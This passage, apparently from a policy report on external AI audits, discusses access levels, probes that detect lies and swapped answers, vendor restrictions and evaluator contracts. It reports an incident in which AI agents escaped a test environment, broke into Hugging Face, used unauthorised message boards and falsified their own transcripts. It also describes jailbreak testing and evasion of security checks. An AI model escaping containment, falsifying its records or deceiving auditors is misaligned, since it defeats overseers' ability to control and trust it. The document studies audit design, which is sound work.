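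A vendor that caps an evaluator at 200 queries has therefore restricted a fairness audit more than one that withholds the weights.

### Answers the developer has swapped

The second task concerned a dishonest developer who, when an auditor asks how the model would judge one case, sends back the model's response to another. In a lending audit, for example, the developer might receive an application that the model would reject and return the response to a similar one that it would approve.

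Goyal and colleagues simulated this with 1,500 small classifiers. For each query, they picked a substitute that was close to the original and got the opposite prediction with similar confidence. They used AUROC to measure how well probes could tell swapped responses from honest ones. A probe given only the predictions scored about 0.50, no better than chance, regardless of its size or the number of queries. Detecting a swap from a "yes" or "no" alone would require already knowing what the model should have answered.

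Performance depended on the level of access. On average across all amounts of data and computing power, access to the raw score added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, and the layer nearest the input added another 0.05, while the layer between them added almost nothing. The resulting average was only about 0.69, but this includes probes that learned from a single query per model, which did little better than chance at any level of access. More queries helped, up to about 100 per model. The layer nearest the input probably helps because it still carries traces of the case that the model actually processed.

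The access an evaluator needs also depends on how carefully the developer cheats. In a variant of the experiment, the developer picked the nearest case with the opposite prediction. These cases were borderline, with raw scores close to zero, and the raw score alone exposed nearly all of the swaps. A more determined developer could also try to invent activations, although Goyal and colleagues expect that to be harder than changing a single answer. If the product is on sale, an evaluator can also send some of the same queries from an ordinary customer's account and compare the answers, which requires no special access.

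### Lies in language models

For the third task, Goyal and colleagues used versions of Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen with 24 to 72 billion parameters, all open-weight language models that anyone can download. The replies came from Liars' Bench, a public dataset that labels each reply as honest or a lie. Its creators had asked the models whether simple statements were true, sometimes with an instruction to deceive. When told to deceive, Llama answered that Bishkek, the capital of Kyrgyzstan, was a traditional dish. A false answer counted as a lie only if the model normally got that statement right. The probe's input included the question and the reply, but not the instruction.

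| What the probe saw | AUROC with 100 transcripts | AUROC with 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Reply text only | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Text and word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| The same and one hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Access to one hidden layer and 100 transcripts gave a better result (0.92) than 3,000 transcripts without a hidden layer (0.90). The 0.90 is a grey-box result because it includes word probabilities, and the black-box result is 0.86. Layers further from the output each added 0.01 or less, and a probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. For this kind of lie, access to one hidden layer helped the auditor about as much as thirty times as many transcripts, and the best result used both.

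The difference between the averages of 0.92 with a hidden layer and 0.90 without one is less reliable than it looks, because most of it comes from Qwen, where the scores were 0.98 and 0.88. The hidden layer did slightly better on Llama and tied on Gemma, but on Mistral the 3,000 transcripts without a hidden layer did better, by 0.88 to 0.85. Without Qwen, the two averages are almost equal. A rule based on one language model could therefore require too much access to another, or too little.

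A bigger problem was that the probes did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of lies, in which a model denied knowing the answer to a hazardous question, deliberately chose a wrong option, or described its own character falsely. Probes with full access and all the data scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on but 0.67 on the new ones. A score of 0.67 means that they rated an honest reply as more suspicious than a lie about a third of the time. When the model deliberately chose a wrong option, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than chance. Extra transcripts made performance on new lies slightly worse on average. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes partly learned to recognise the effects of an instruction to lie, which would be absent when a model lies for another reason. An auditor looking for new kinds of deception should expect a score closer to 0.67, even with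 access to every hidden layer.

### Access levels for the EU's Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models calls for developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define the term in detail. In January 2026, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues proposed three levels of access in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* and matched them to three standards named in the Code.

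Access Level 1 corresponds to "best practice" and would suit a minor update or a model that poses little risk. Before release, the evaluator can query the model, versions from earlier in training, and versions not trained to refuse harmful requests. The evaluator can also switch off the safety filters. The developer supplies the model's standing instructions, a list of sensitive topics in the training data, and figures on how well the filters work.

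Access Level 2, the "state of the art", is meant for models that are much more capable than their predecessors. It adds word probabilities, the safety filters' responses, a detailed account of the developer's own test methods, and permission to train the model further on the evaluator's data. Access Level 3 goes beyond current practice and adds activations and gradients, a detailed breakdown of the training data, and full internal test reports.

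The proposal gives evaluators at least 20 business days at the first two levels and more at the third. Evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both released in 2025, had about a week. In a week, evaluators can run existing tests but can seldom design new ones or repeat those that failed, and they may not have time to read any extra documents the developer provides.

Charnock and colleagues consider the second level of access clearly feasible for developers. They based the levels on public information about what companies already provide, so they may have misjudged current practice. They also acknowledge that others could read the Code differently.

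They also write that different kinds of access do not appear to substitute for one another, while Goyal and colleagues conclude that they can. The experiments support each view for different questions. When the probe saw only predictions, it did not detect a swapped answer, however many queries it made. Charnock and colleagues similarly write that backdoors are very hard to find from outside, even with the full training data. For fairness gaps, the number of queries mattered most, so a vendor that refuses to show activations could reasonably offer a larger query allowance instead. That offer would not help an evaluator who suspects the vendor of swapping answers.

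### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4) describe how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion about a developer, and how much the auditor has to rely on the company's word. Their cost estimates are rough.

| Level | Time and cost | Main access | What could still escape notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Queries to several versions, word scores, written reasoning, some internal information | Abilities that take skill to draw out; practice that differs from the documents; any deliberate concealment |
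| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Grey-box access, samples of logs and training data, decision records, staff interviews | Problems outside the samples; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models, all training data, any process or decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
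| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

For most readers, the important step is from AAL-1 to AAL-2. At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on formal statements by company staff. At AAL-2, the auditor checks that the audited model is the one customers receive and repeats a sample of the company's own tests, which can expose a company that published only its best results. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for developers of the most capable models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026 they judged AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, and hoped investment might make both possible during 2027. They designed AAL-4 for cases such as an agreement between the United States and China, in which each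 side would assume the other might cheat.

The level names can be misleading. Charnock and colleagues label their first level "black-box" although it includes the model's written reasoning, and AAL-1 also includes word scores. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* defines access to word scores as grey-box. A buyer comparing two audit reports should therefore compare the lists of what each evaluator received.

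A hospital testing a sepsis alert can ask its evaluator to state what the test could have missed, as in the last column of the table. It does not need unannounced inspections.

### Matching the question to the access

The next table lists the least access that can answer each question. It assumes the vendor is honest, except where the question is about honesty.

| Question | Least access | Condition or limit |
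|---|---|---|
| How often are the alerts right on our wards? | Black-box, with the hospital's own patient records | Enough real cases of the condition |
| Do two groups get different results? | Black-box | About 2,500 queries per group for a margin of ±3 points |
| Why do they get different results? | Outside-the-box: training data and training procedure | Does not show how large the difference is |
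| Can users get dangerous help from a chatbot? | Black-box | Can prove that a failure exists, but not that none does |
| Did the model refuse, or did a filter block the request? | Black-box, with filters that the evaluator can switch off | The developer has to provide the switch |
| Do refusals hide harmful abilities? | Permission to train the model further | A version without refusal training gives a partial answer |
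| Are these the model's real answers? | Grey-box for crude swaps; hidden layers for careful ones | Predictions alone did no better than chance |
| Is a language model's reply a lie? | Grey-box for a rough answer; one hidden layer for a better one | Reliable only for kinds of lie the detector has trained on |
| Did the company follow its own safety rules? | Outside-the-box: decision records and staff interviews | A sample can miss violations elsewhere |
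| Has the company hidden a training run? | Outside-the-box: complete records of computing power | Requires AAL-3 or higher |

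## How intellectual-property claims remove parts of a test, and the vendors' case for them

A vendor can agree to an outside test but refuse the access needed to answer the buyer's question. It may withhold the model or its records, forbid the evaluator to publish, or close the evaluator's account. Vendors have good reasons for some of these restrictions, but those reasons often do not justify the others.

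### Withheld code, weights and training data

The companies behind the leading chatbots often do not disclose a model's architecture, size or training data. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, describe how researchers worked around this. Most outside testing they knew of concentrated on models from Meta and OpenAI. Meta's Llama had downloadable weights, so researchers could test it on their own computers without an account that Meta could suspend. OpenAI's models were closed but very widely used. Researchers could therefore test Llama more deeply, but a fault found in its activations might not exist in ChatGPT, which then had over 100 million weekly users.

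Downloaded weights also stay the same. A developer can change or retire a hosted model before anyone repeats the test.

An evaluator without access to the training data cannot check whether it contains the test questions. A model trained on those questions can score well from memory, and the evaluator can rule this out only by writing new ones. Similarly, if a hospital tests a model on the same 2023 patients the vendor trained it on, the result will overstate how well the model performs on new patients.

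### Licences that forbid benchmarks

A customer may be free to test a product but have no right to tell anyone the result. Database companies have used such terms for decades. They are usually called "DeWitt clauses", after David DeWitt, a University of Wisconsin computer scientist who published benchmarks in the early 1980s in which Oracle's database did badly. Oracle then barred its customers from publishing benchmarks without permission, and other database companies adopted similar terms. According to a reply in *DeWitt Clause*, a thread on Google's developer forum, customers of Google's Cloud Spanner database need written consent to publish benchmark results. Some contracts cover more than benchmarks. A sample clause in Law Insider's *Common use of No Benchmarks Clause in Contracts* covers "the results of any Product testing", which would include a hospital's study of diagnoses the product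 missed.

Some AI companies' terms restrict benchmarking or attach conditions to it. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, says Luma AI, which makes video generators, restricts publishing "benchmarks or performance information". It also reports that Fireworks AI, which hosts models for developers, prohibits competitive benchmarking. Amazon's terms for Bedrock, its service for renting models, are milder. A customer who publishes a benchmark of Amazon's services gives Amazon the right to benchmark the customer's products and publish the results, even if the customer's own terms forbid it. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, claims a similar right and also requires anyone who publishes a benchmark to include everything needed to repeat it.

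Cloudflare's condition is reasonable for a speed test, because it lets the company check an unfavourable result. A hospital could not fully meet the condition without publishing patients' records.

A vendor that can veto publication can distort the evidence without falsifying anything. If Epic had been able to block all but the best outside validation of its first sepsis model, buyers would have seen an AUROC that matched the top of Epic's own range, but not the University of Michigan's much lower result.

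Other licence terms limit what an evaluator can do with a model's outputs. Llama 2's licence ended a user's access if the user relied on the model's outputs in intellectual-property litigation. A ban on reverse engineering might stop an evaluator from training an imitation of a closed model to study it, even if the evaluator never sold the imitation.

The terms may also change after purchase. Newman and Sawicki (2026), in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, examined 86 generative AI tools and found that the overwhelming majority let the provider, but not the user, change the terms at any time. A vendor could therefore add a benchmarking ban after a buyer has checked for one and signed.

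### Tests that the vendor runs or hosts

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation, in which three researchers worked for six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. OpenAI could redact anything non-public from their report. The researchers could not query the main model involved, so they could not recreate the situation and measure how often it would do the same.

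This investigation followed an incident, and six days may have been enough for the seven questions. But an evaluator who discovers something unexpected on the third day needs to be free to add questions.

A vendor can shape a result just as much by choosing the data and definitions, as Epic did when it used billing codes to define sepsis. Developers of general-purpose models also publish reports on their own safety tests, but Longpre and colleagues consider these largely irreproducible.

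### Records of live use

UnitedHealth, a US health insurer, used a tool called nH Predict to help decide how long to pay for elderly patients' care after a hospital stay. The tool predicted how long each patient would take to recover. UnitedHealth also owned the company that made the tool, so it was both vendor and deployer. Cofone recounts in *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* that the insurer fought for years to limit what it had to disclose.

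The company called nH Predict a "care-support tool", but the health news outlet STAT found that managers had set staff a target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of its predictions. A test of the model alone would not have revealed the target. It might even have overstated the model's accuracy, because a prediction looks correct if staff end the patient's stay on the predicted date.

The company's own records contained warning signs. A US Senate investigation found that the company's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it started using the tool. According to a lawsuit, the company reversed about nine in ten of the denials that patients appealed, but fewer than one patient in 500 appealed.

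These figures do not show that 90% of all denials were wrong, since patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. With access to the records, an evaluator could have asked doctors to review 200 randomly chosen denials, which would have measured the share of wrong denials to within about 7 percentage points. Patients and their lawyers could not do this, and a court did not order the company to produce internal documents until March 2026.

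### Banned accounts and legal threats

Testing whether a chatbot's safeguards work requires trying to get past them. In 2024, the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited many such attempts. Longpre and colleagues considered OpenAI's enforcement often lax, but they knew of researchers whose accounts OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection or Midjourney had suspended. Their evidence comes from informal conversations among people who do this work, so it cannot show how common suspensions are.

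The artist Reid Southen, a co-author of the paper, found that Midjourney's image generator produced images very close to copyrighted ones. Midjourney banned him repeatedly and changed its terms to threaten legal action against users who try to infringe others' rights. The paper puts the cost of such suspensions at hundreds of dollars. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) objects that the paper gives no support for that figure, and notes that Southen opened two more accounts and finished the project.

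In another case the Office describes, a ban did narrow a study. Researchers were testing "jailbreaks", prompts worded to get round a chatbot's safeguards. Baidu, the Chinese search company, suspended accounts after repeated failed attempts on its chatbot Ernie, so the researchers left Ernie out of their main study and ran only a small experiment on it. They reported no trouble testing OpenAI's, Microsoft's and Google's chatbots.

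Bans like these leave a system that looks safe almost untested. If a company closes an evaluator's account after 20 failed jailbreaks, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence only that such attempts succeed less than about 14% of the time.

A lawsuit is a less likely but more expensive threat. A large majority of the terms that Newman and Sawicki studied require users to bring disputes in the provider's home territory. About half require arbitration, often with an exception for intellectual-property disputes, which a vendor is most likely to want to take to court.

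### How a ward trial becomes a controlled test

A hospital could test the earlier claim that at least one sepsis alert in five will be for a patient whom no doctor has started treating. It could run the system silently for six months, then show the alerts to nurses and record what they do. The vendor's restrictions can reduce this trial in five steps.

1. The vendor insists on running the model on its own servers, using past records that the hospital sends. Some of the test results in those records may have reached the ward later than the recorded time suggests. The model may then use information that nobody had at that moment, so the evaluator can no longer be sure that an alert would have come before treatment.
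2. The vendor replaces the hospital's records with 1,000 cases of its own, half of them septic. A model like the detector in the earlier example would then get 90% of its alerts right in the test but only about 15.5% on the wards, which is below the one in five claimed.
3. The vendor withholds its records of how staff at other hospitals responded to alerts. The evaluator cannot estimate how many would lead to treatment.
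4. The vendor allows one week of testing on one version. After the next update, the result describes a product that the hospital does not use.
5. The licence forbids publication, so another hospital cannot compare the result with its own.

The evaluator can now report only that, on cases the vendor chose, 90% of one version's alerts were right. Even if true, this result can lead the hospital to buy a product that doesn't meet the original claim. The second step weakens the test most, but it is the easiest for a hospital to refuse, because the hospital can test on its own patients' cases.

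### The vendors' reasons

Vendors have reason to fear copying even when they offer only black-box access. Goyal and colleagues note that outsiders can use ordinary queries to work out features of a model, extract some of its training data or train another model to imitate it (distillation).

Simple models are especially exposed. Suppose a risk score combines 80 inputs in a weighted formula and reports a probability $p$:

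$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_{80}x_{80}.$$

The formula has 81 unknown numbers, and each exact probability gives one equation, so an evaluator who can choose the inputs freely can recover the formula with 81 well-chosen queries. Rounding the probabilities, or showing only "alert" or "no alert", makes this much harder. For a model like this, grey-box access comes close to white-box access, so vendors have a real reason to hesitate before showing exact scores.

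Leaks can also help attackers. Someone who obtains a chatbot's weights can train away its refusals, and the developer cannot recall the copy. NTIA warns that giving outsiders access can endanger trade secrets and the controls that prevent misuse. But one response to its consultation cited the same danger as a reason for deeper testing. If a thief could do more harm with the weights than a customer can do with the product, an evaluator needs similar access to measure the additional harm.

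Some of the information an evaluator needs belongs to people other than the vendor. For example, an evaluator checking a lending tool for discrimination may need personal data about loan applicants. A vendor that has promised its customers confidentiality cannot waive that promise on their behalf, though it may be able to remove names or ask for consent.

The legal argument for secrecy is that disclosure can end a trade secret. Tschider, in *Beyond the "Black Box"*, a 2021 law article, adds that publishing an algorithm may achieve little, because its creators may be unable to explain a complex one, and an explanation may go out of date as the algorithm keeps learning. She proposes that companies disclose details of training, processes and the wider system, and permit black-box testing. The article therefore supports keeping an algorithm secret, but offers little support to a vendor that also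 wants to keep its validation methods secret.

Vendors also warn that people who know how a system works will manipulate it, or "game" it. Cofone replies that gaming requires the system to rely on things people can easily change without really improving their standing. Someone who pays bills on time to get a better credit score has also become a safer borrower. The vendors' argument is much stronger for a chatbot's safety filter. Rewording a request is easy and does not make it less dangerous, so a vendor has good reason not to publish the list of words the filter blocks.

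### Which restrictions these reasons support

| Restriction | Best reason for it | What the reason does not justify withholding |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the weights | A leaked copy can serve competitors and attackers indefinitely | Supervised inspection on the vendor's machines |
| Keeping the training data | Privacy, and the commercial value of the selection | A confidential account of whose records it contains and how the vendor defined a correct answer |
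| Limiting queries | Copying and running costs | A few thousand queries for a named evaluator under contract |
| Banning publication | A badly configured test can mislead buyers | Results from a test whose method the evaluator explains |
| Keeping records of live use | Patients' and customers' privacy | Totals, and samples without names |
| Closing accounts | Researchers and criminals may send similar requests | Access for identified researchers who follow agreed rules |

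Vendors have a strong case for refusing to give evaluators a copy of a model's weights. They would have to trust the evaluator's security as well as its honesty, and a single leak could be permanent. Their case for refusing inspection on their own machines is weaker, because technical safeguards exist for that kind of access.

None of the reasons justifies withholding overall error rates from a buyer. The fact that a model misses 40% of sepsis cases does not let a competitor rebuild it, show an attacker how to cause a miss, or identify any patient. A vendor could still reasonably hold back some detail. A list of the prompts that defeat a safety filter would help attackers until the vendor fixes the fault, so the vendor can delay releasing it. An error rate for a group of three patients could reveal something about one of them, so the vendor can combine small groups.

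Poor test results can count as trade secrets, and a confidentiality agreement protects them when a buyer sees them. Publication would end the secrecy, but much of the commercial value of hiding a bad result comes from buyers not knowing about it. Cofone argues that withholding validation results hides flaws that harm the public and gives the public nothing in return. He suggests answering a refusal by asking exactly what this particular disclosure would compromise.

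A vendor might argue that it will run fewer internal tests if customers can demand every result. This incentive is plausible, and it gives buyers good reason to specify the required tests in the contract. If a vendor has no performance data to share, the buyer has a reason to consider other vendors.

### Testing without permission under US law

Researchers who test a public product without the vendor's consent have worried about section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids circumventing technology that controls access to a copyrighted work, such as the encryption on a film disc. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the Copyright Office's advice. One already covers good-faith security research, but it is unclear whether racial bias in a chatbot counts as a security flaw. So in the 2024 round, researchers and the Hacking Policy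 Council, an advocacy group, sought an exemption for research into the "trustworthiness" of AI.

The U.S. Copyright Office recommended refusing the proposed exemption, and the Librarian of Congress adopted its recommendations in full (*Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding*, 2024). The Office thought the research was valuable and probably non-infringing. It recommended refusal because the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control over their own online services, and section 1201 probably did not apply to what the researchers wanted to do.

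The Office considered whether each of the researchers' methods was circumvention. A banned researcher who opens a new account still logs in with a valid password, and most district courts that have considered the issue do not count using valid credentials as circumvention. Breaking the login system could count. A researcher who waits between queries is obeying a rate limit. Switching internet addresses did not appear to be circumvention either, though the evidence on this was thin. Jailbreak prompts go through the same process as any other prompt, and a safeguard that lets through countless differently worded requests does not control access as a lock does. The Office reached a similar view of further training, partly because such training can weaken a model's safeguards by accident.

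NTIA agreed with the Office about accounts and rate limits but not about all jailbreaks. It thought that a prompt that makes a model reveal hidden instructions it was trained to protect does circumvent an access control. NTIA also accepted researchers' statements that the law deterred them. The Office wanted evidence of a specific project that someone had abandoned because of section 1201, and found none. That standard is hard to meet, because researchers who give up for fear of a lawsuit rarely say so publicly. But the Office was also concerned that granting an exemption as a precaution could imply that similar research without one is illegal.

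Supporters of the exemption still welcomed part of the decision. Cohen, in *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers*, written for HackerOne, a company that connects organisations with security researchers, says the decision clearly puts common methods outside section 1201. The Office said only that a violation was unlikely on the evidence before it, and a court could disagree. The decision also does not protect against claims for breach of contract, as a lawyer for the exemption's opponents pointed out at the hearing.

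Researchers also fear the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. An auditor quoted by Farley and Lansang called legal risk probably the biggest barrier to the work, because the Act was thought to make it a crime to break a website's terms. Courts have since narrowed the Act, but researchers still fear it. In 2022, the Justice Department announced that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. HackerOne (2025) told the White House's science office that this policy does not explicitly cover tests for toxic content and other harms unrelated to security.

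In October 2026, the U.S. Copyright Office announced that it intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, according to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*. The security-research exemption would therefore continue. The Office will examine the contested medical-device renewal afresh, and has grouped it and the petitions for new or wider exemptions into ten classes. Supporters' evidence is due on December 7, 2026, and opponents' on February 22, 2027. The renewed exemptions would run from October 2027 to October 2030.

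### Safe harbours for researchers

A safe harbour is a promise not to penalise people who follow agreed rules. In early 2024, several AI developers made such promises to people who reported ordinary security holes, but generally not to those who got a model to produce hate speech or dangerous advice. Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers extend the protection, through legal and technical measures, to good-faith research into any behaviour that their usage policies forbid.

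In the legal part, the company promises not to sue, treats the research as authorised under the hacking law, and waives any terms of use that would prohibit it. In return, researchers must leave other people's data alone, report faults promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The company should not be the only one to decide whether a researcher acted in good faith, a power that Meta and Anthropic had reserved. No company can promise immunity from prosecution, so a researcher who gets an image generator to produce illegal material could still face criminal charges.

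The technical part, protecting researchers' accounts, is harder because an automated system has to respond to a request for malware immediately, while a court can judge a researcher's conduct afterwards. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or non-profit organisations vet researchers, give them traceable access keys and take responsibility for any misuse. Meta had already used the University of Michigan as an intermediary for research on its social media data. A company could still choose only friendly partners, so the proposal also includes a transparent appeals process and reinstatement after a mistaken ban.

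OpenAI responded to a draft of the proposal by extending its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". This was a real concession, though the published proposal describes its scope as unclear. When the proposal was published in March 2024, Meta's and Anthropic's safe harbours still covered only traditional security research.

Even if every developer adopted the proposal, it would mainly help people testing products that anyone can sign up for. It would not help a patients' group test Epic's sepsis model, because Epic sells to hospitals and the group could not get an account.

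## Writing the access agreement between developer and evaluator

An evaluator who needs more access than a customer account provides has to negotiate an access agreement, a contract that sets what the evaluator may see, test, keep and publish. Outsiders seldom learn what these contracts contain. The inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 is an exception, because OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the inquiry's scope and terms.

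### The terms at OpenAI

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, carried out the investigation described in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI set the period they could examine, June 26 to July 13, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. METR took no payment, but the team used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could redact any non-public information other than the scope and terms. To protect its intellectual property, it also allowed at most thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' written reasoning.

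The original plan allowed two days on site. In its first draft, the team wrote that it could not draw confident conclusions, because it did not know how complete the records were and had received the largest set late on the last day. OpenAI then invited the team back twice.

| Visit | Agent transcripts available | Entries from the agents' message board | Limit on automated analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
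| July 29–31 | About 80, later 285 | 150,000, later 1.2 million | 40 million tokens a minute |
| August 5–6 | About 285 | 1.2 million | 180 million |
| August 15–16 | About 1,300 | 1.2 million | 400 million |

The team learned only on its third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, which record each agent's actions and reasoning. This became one of the report's main findings, and the team would have missed it in two days on the original terms.

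### Questions in scope and model version

A developer wants a closed list of questions so that an inquiry into one incident does not become a search through the whole company, but an evaluator needs to be able to follow up on whatever it finds.

Six of the seven questions in METR's agreement with OpenAI closely resembled ones that METR had published a day before the agreement. OpenAI added the seventh, which asked whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour. The agreement left out three topics from METR's list: whether the incident belonged to a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. METR also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its plans for repair.

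The dates narrowed the inquiry further. OpenAI said it chose June 26 because a model first gained administrator access to the affected system that day, but the agreement did not let METR check this. OpenAI has said publicly that agents had used unauthorised message boards since May and were still compromising its systems after July 13.

A workable clause sets the main questions and lets the evaluator propose more as the work goes on. The developer may refuse these additions, but only in writing, and the evaluator may publish a list of the refusals. METR listed the excluded topics, so readers can tell that it never looked for a broader pattern.

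The clause on the model version has to let the developer keep improving its product while recognizing that the evaluator's results apply only to what it tested. The agreement can identify the tested version by a fixed label, require the developer to list every later change, and let the evaluator repeat a few tests on the version customers get. The label should cover both the version number and the settings written into the scope.

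OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* recommends that evaluators go beyond a version number and disclose the system tested, the tools and software around it, the methods used to draw out its abilities, the resources available and the checks made on the results. An evaluator can publish these details only if the confidentiality clause permits it, so that clause needs to match the one identifying the system.

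### Depth of access, time and queries

The developer would rather release too little at first than too much, since it cannot take back what an evaluator has seen. But the evaluator often cannot say in advance which file will matter. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that testers by default get models and information meant for the public, and get more when the test requires it. Some have had access to the model's written reasoning or to versions without safety training. A fair agreement ties each item of access to a question, as in the earlier table of least access, and sets a deadline for the developer to answer requests for more access.

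The investigators at OpenAI could read the agents' raw reasoning but could not query the research model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either. Restricting access to a model that has just attacked another company is a sensible precaution, but an agreement could require the developer to preserve the model and, once it is safe, run the evaluator's queries on it in an isolated system.

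The agreement needs to set time limits and query limits together. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. If the average was five million, one search through all 1,300 would take 2.7 hours at the first visit's query limit and 16 minutes at the last visit's. METR's team ran twelve such searches, each for a different kind of behaviour. Together they would have taken more than 32 of the 48 hours in a two-day visit at the first limit, and a little over three at the last. Even with the higher limit, the team had no time to study much of what three of the searches returned, including one for attempts to evade security checks.

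The developer has good reason to want an end date, because outside visitors take up the time of staff who may be dealing with an emergency. The evaluator can accommodate one by calculating beforehand how much access it needs. For example, a fairness test with 2,500 queries for each of two groups needs 5,000 queries, plus a reserve for repeats. The access period should start when the developer has delivered the agreed records. Otherwise a late delivery uses up the evaluator's time, as it did on the first visit.

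The short schedule also forced the team to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but could not rule them out. The agreement should therefore specify which tools the evaluator may use. A developer will object to sending its transcripts to a competitor's model, but an open-weight model from another organization, run on the developer's own machines, would avoid that problem.

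### Data and staff

A developer that picks which records to share can omit evidence of a problem, deliberately or by accident, without altering any file. OpenAI assembled the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check how much these transcripts covered, the team drew 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and tried to trace each to the transcript of the agent that wrote it. Fifteen of the messages concerned the Hugging Face attack, and the team could trace only three of those. OpenAI repeated the exercise with about 300 messages and could trace 25%.

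For the third visit, OpenAI ran a simple search, like the one METR had proposed, for transcripts that mentioned the message board. The team drew another 100 messages, traced 93 to the exact action, and believed it had found the agents that wrote six more. One untraced message in 100 means, with 95% confidence, that agents outside the set wrote less than about 5% of the messages.

Other agreements could copy this arrangement. The evaluator writes the search rule, the developer runs it, and the evaluator checks a random sample for gaps. The developer can then keep outsiders off its systems, as OpenAI did, and the evaluator does not have to accept the developer's selection unchecked. A hospital could use the same method on a vendor's complaint records, by checking whether they include the complaints it made.

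Evaluators also need to question the people who know how the records were produced. The team at OpenAI spoke with nine researchers in some depth. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions in writing for METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerns an Anthropic risk report. The clause can provide for both formats, since written answers leave a record and conversations let the evaluator follow up on vague replies. It can also cap the hours that staff must give.

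### Confidentiality

OpenAI has published excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. One excerpt defines confidential information to include what OpenAI tells the evaluator, the evaluator's work product and the terms of the contract. An evaluator bound by this definition needs OpenAI's permission to reveal a finding or the conditions of the test. Another excerpt ends the duty of confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, which stay protected as long as they remain secret. Since a bad test result can qualify as a trade secret, that exception could cover the findings buyers most need.

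Developers have reason to worry about leaks, and an evaluator can offer safeguards beyond a signed agreement. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers on a project may see an unreleased model's outputs, and they refer to the model by an animal codename, even among themselves. METR trains staff with mock questioning and keeps a log of slips. It also holds a SOC 2 Type I certificate, which means an outside auditor examined the design of its security controls at one point in time. According to METR's *Updates*, attackers still stole a key to public models in 2026 and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

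Confidentiality can also affect what evaluators say outside their reports. METR's policy is that, outside official communications, staff should not make sweeping remarks about what a company's models can do, even true ones. A careless comment could reveal an unreleased product. But this restriction also means that the people who know most about the industry's unreleased models say less about them in public.

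The best compromise keeps the developer's material confidential for a fixed term and gives the evaluator ownership of the findings, which the evaluator may publish subject only to the redaction clause. OpenAI's excerpts allow disclosures required by law, provided OpenAI has a chance to object first. They contain no exception for warning a public authority about a serious danger, so an evaluator should ask for one.

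### Redaction and publication

A redaction right lets the company remove particular information from a report, while an approval right lets it block the whole report. OpenAI's excerpts require written approval before publication, which the company says it uses to check confidentiality and factual accuracy. A company that can withhold approval over accuracy can block findings about its own system by disputing them.

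The approval rule creates another problem for evaluators who test before release. Under another excerpt, research results are not confidential, and need no approval, if they come from a version generally available to the public. Results from earlier versions stay confidential, even if the company later releases a slightly different one. An evaluator who found a fault in an early version would therefore have to find it again in the public product before disclosing it without approval. The agreement could avoid this by treating the two versions as the same unless the developer shows that a change affected the result.

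OpenAI had the right to redact anything non-public, which covered almost everything the team had learned because the incident took place on internal systems. It redacted details such as how it had trained the research model. Some redactions make the report harder to check. For example, METR first calculated that 7.5% of the agents' activity on the message board was missing because of system resets, then revised the figure to 3–4%, and OpenAI redacted the reasons for the change.

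The cap on excerpts had a similar effect. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times. For publication, the team paraphrased many of the quotations and dropped one it did not understand well enough to paraphrase. Readers cannot tell whether a paraphrase makes an agent sound more or less deliberate than it was. Developers have some reason to limit excerpts, because a competitor can train an imitation on a model's written reasoning, but a few dozen more short excerpts would add very little to that risk.

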